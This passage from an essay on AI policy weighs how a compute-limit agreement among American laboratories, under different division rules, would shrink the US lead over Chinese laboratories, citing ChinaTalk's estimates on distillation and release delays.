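An agreement among American laboratories would leave their Chinese rivals free to use all the compute they could get. In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese laboratories were 6–7 months behind the American ones, and would be 13–14 months behind if they could not learn from American advances. This learning, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", includes distillation, copying efficient methods that American laboratories have proved, and buying training data months later at a lower price. The true gap may be about two months longer, because American laboratories often use their best models internally before releasing them.

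The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which the Institute for Progress estimates should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would reduce the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. Because returns to compute are roughly logarithmic, even a large cut would reduce the lead less than one might expect.

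The division rule affects how much of the lead remains. A sixteenfold difference is four doublings, so on these numbers each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months. Suppose that A is the leading American developer and would use 500 units without a limit, that Chinese compute stays the same, and that distillation still recovers 6.5 months.

| Rule | A's units | Lead lost | Lead left, from 6.5 months |
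|---|---|---|---|
| Equal losses | 325 | 2.0 months | 4.5 months |
| Proportional | 200 | 4.3 months | 2.2 months |
| Talmud | 150 | 5.6 months | 0.9 months |
| Equal awards | 100 | 7.5 months | none (about 1 month behind) |

This arithmetic is rough because it applies an estimate for whole groups of laboratories to a single developer. But it suggests that equal amounts, which C prefers, could end the United States' lead, and A would certainly make that argument in the negotiations. The lead would shrink less if Chinese laboratories had fewer American advances to copy, and more if the American limit stayed fixed while Chinese compute increased, since every doubling of Chinese compute would remove another 3.25 months.

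ChinaTalk doubts the objection that Chinese laboratories may get more from each chip, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and Chinese efficiency improvements also spread to American companies. The estimate for distillation is less certain because it relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments.

American laboratories are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences held, the American lead would be longer to begin with, but slowing American development would do less to slow China, because Chinese laboratories would be relying more on their own work.

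ChinaTalk also considers a rule that lets laboratories keep improving their models but makes them wait longer before release. If they held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The delay would protect the lead better than a compute limit, but it would not slow capability growth inside the laboratories.

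Chinese laboratories could also join the agreement, as Amodei envisages in his third step. The state newspaper China Daily complained that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). But if both countries cut their compute by 60%, the American laboratories would still have 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, and China would have the same reason as C to ask for equal amounts.
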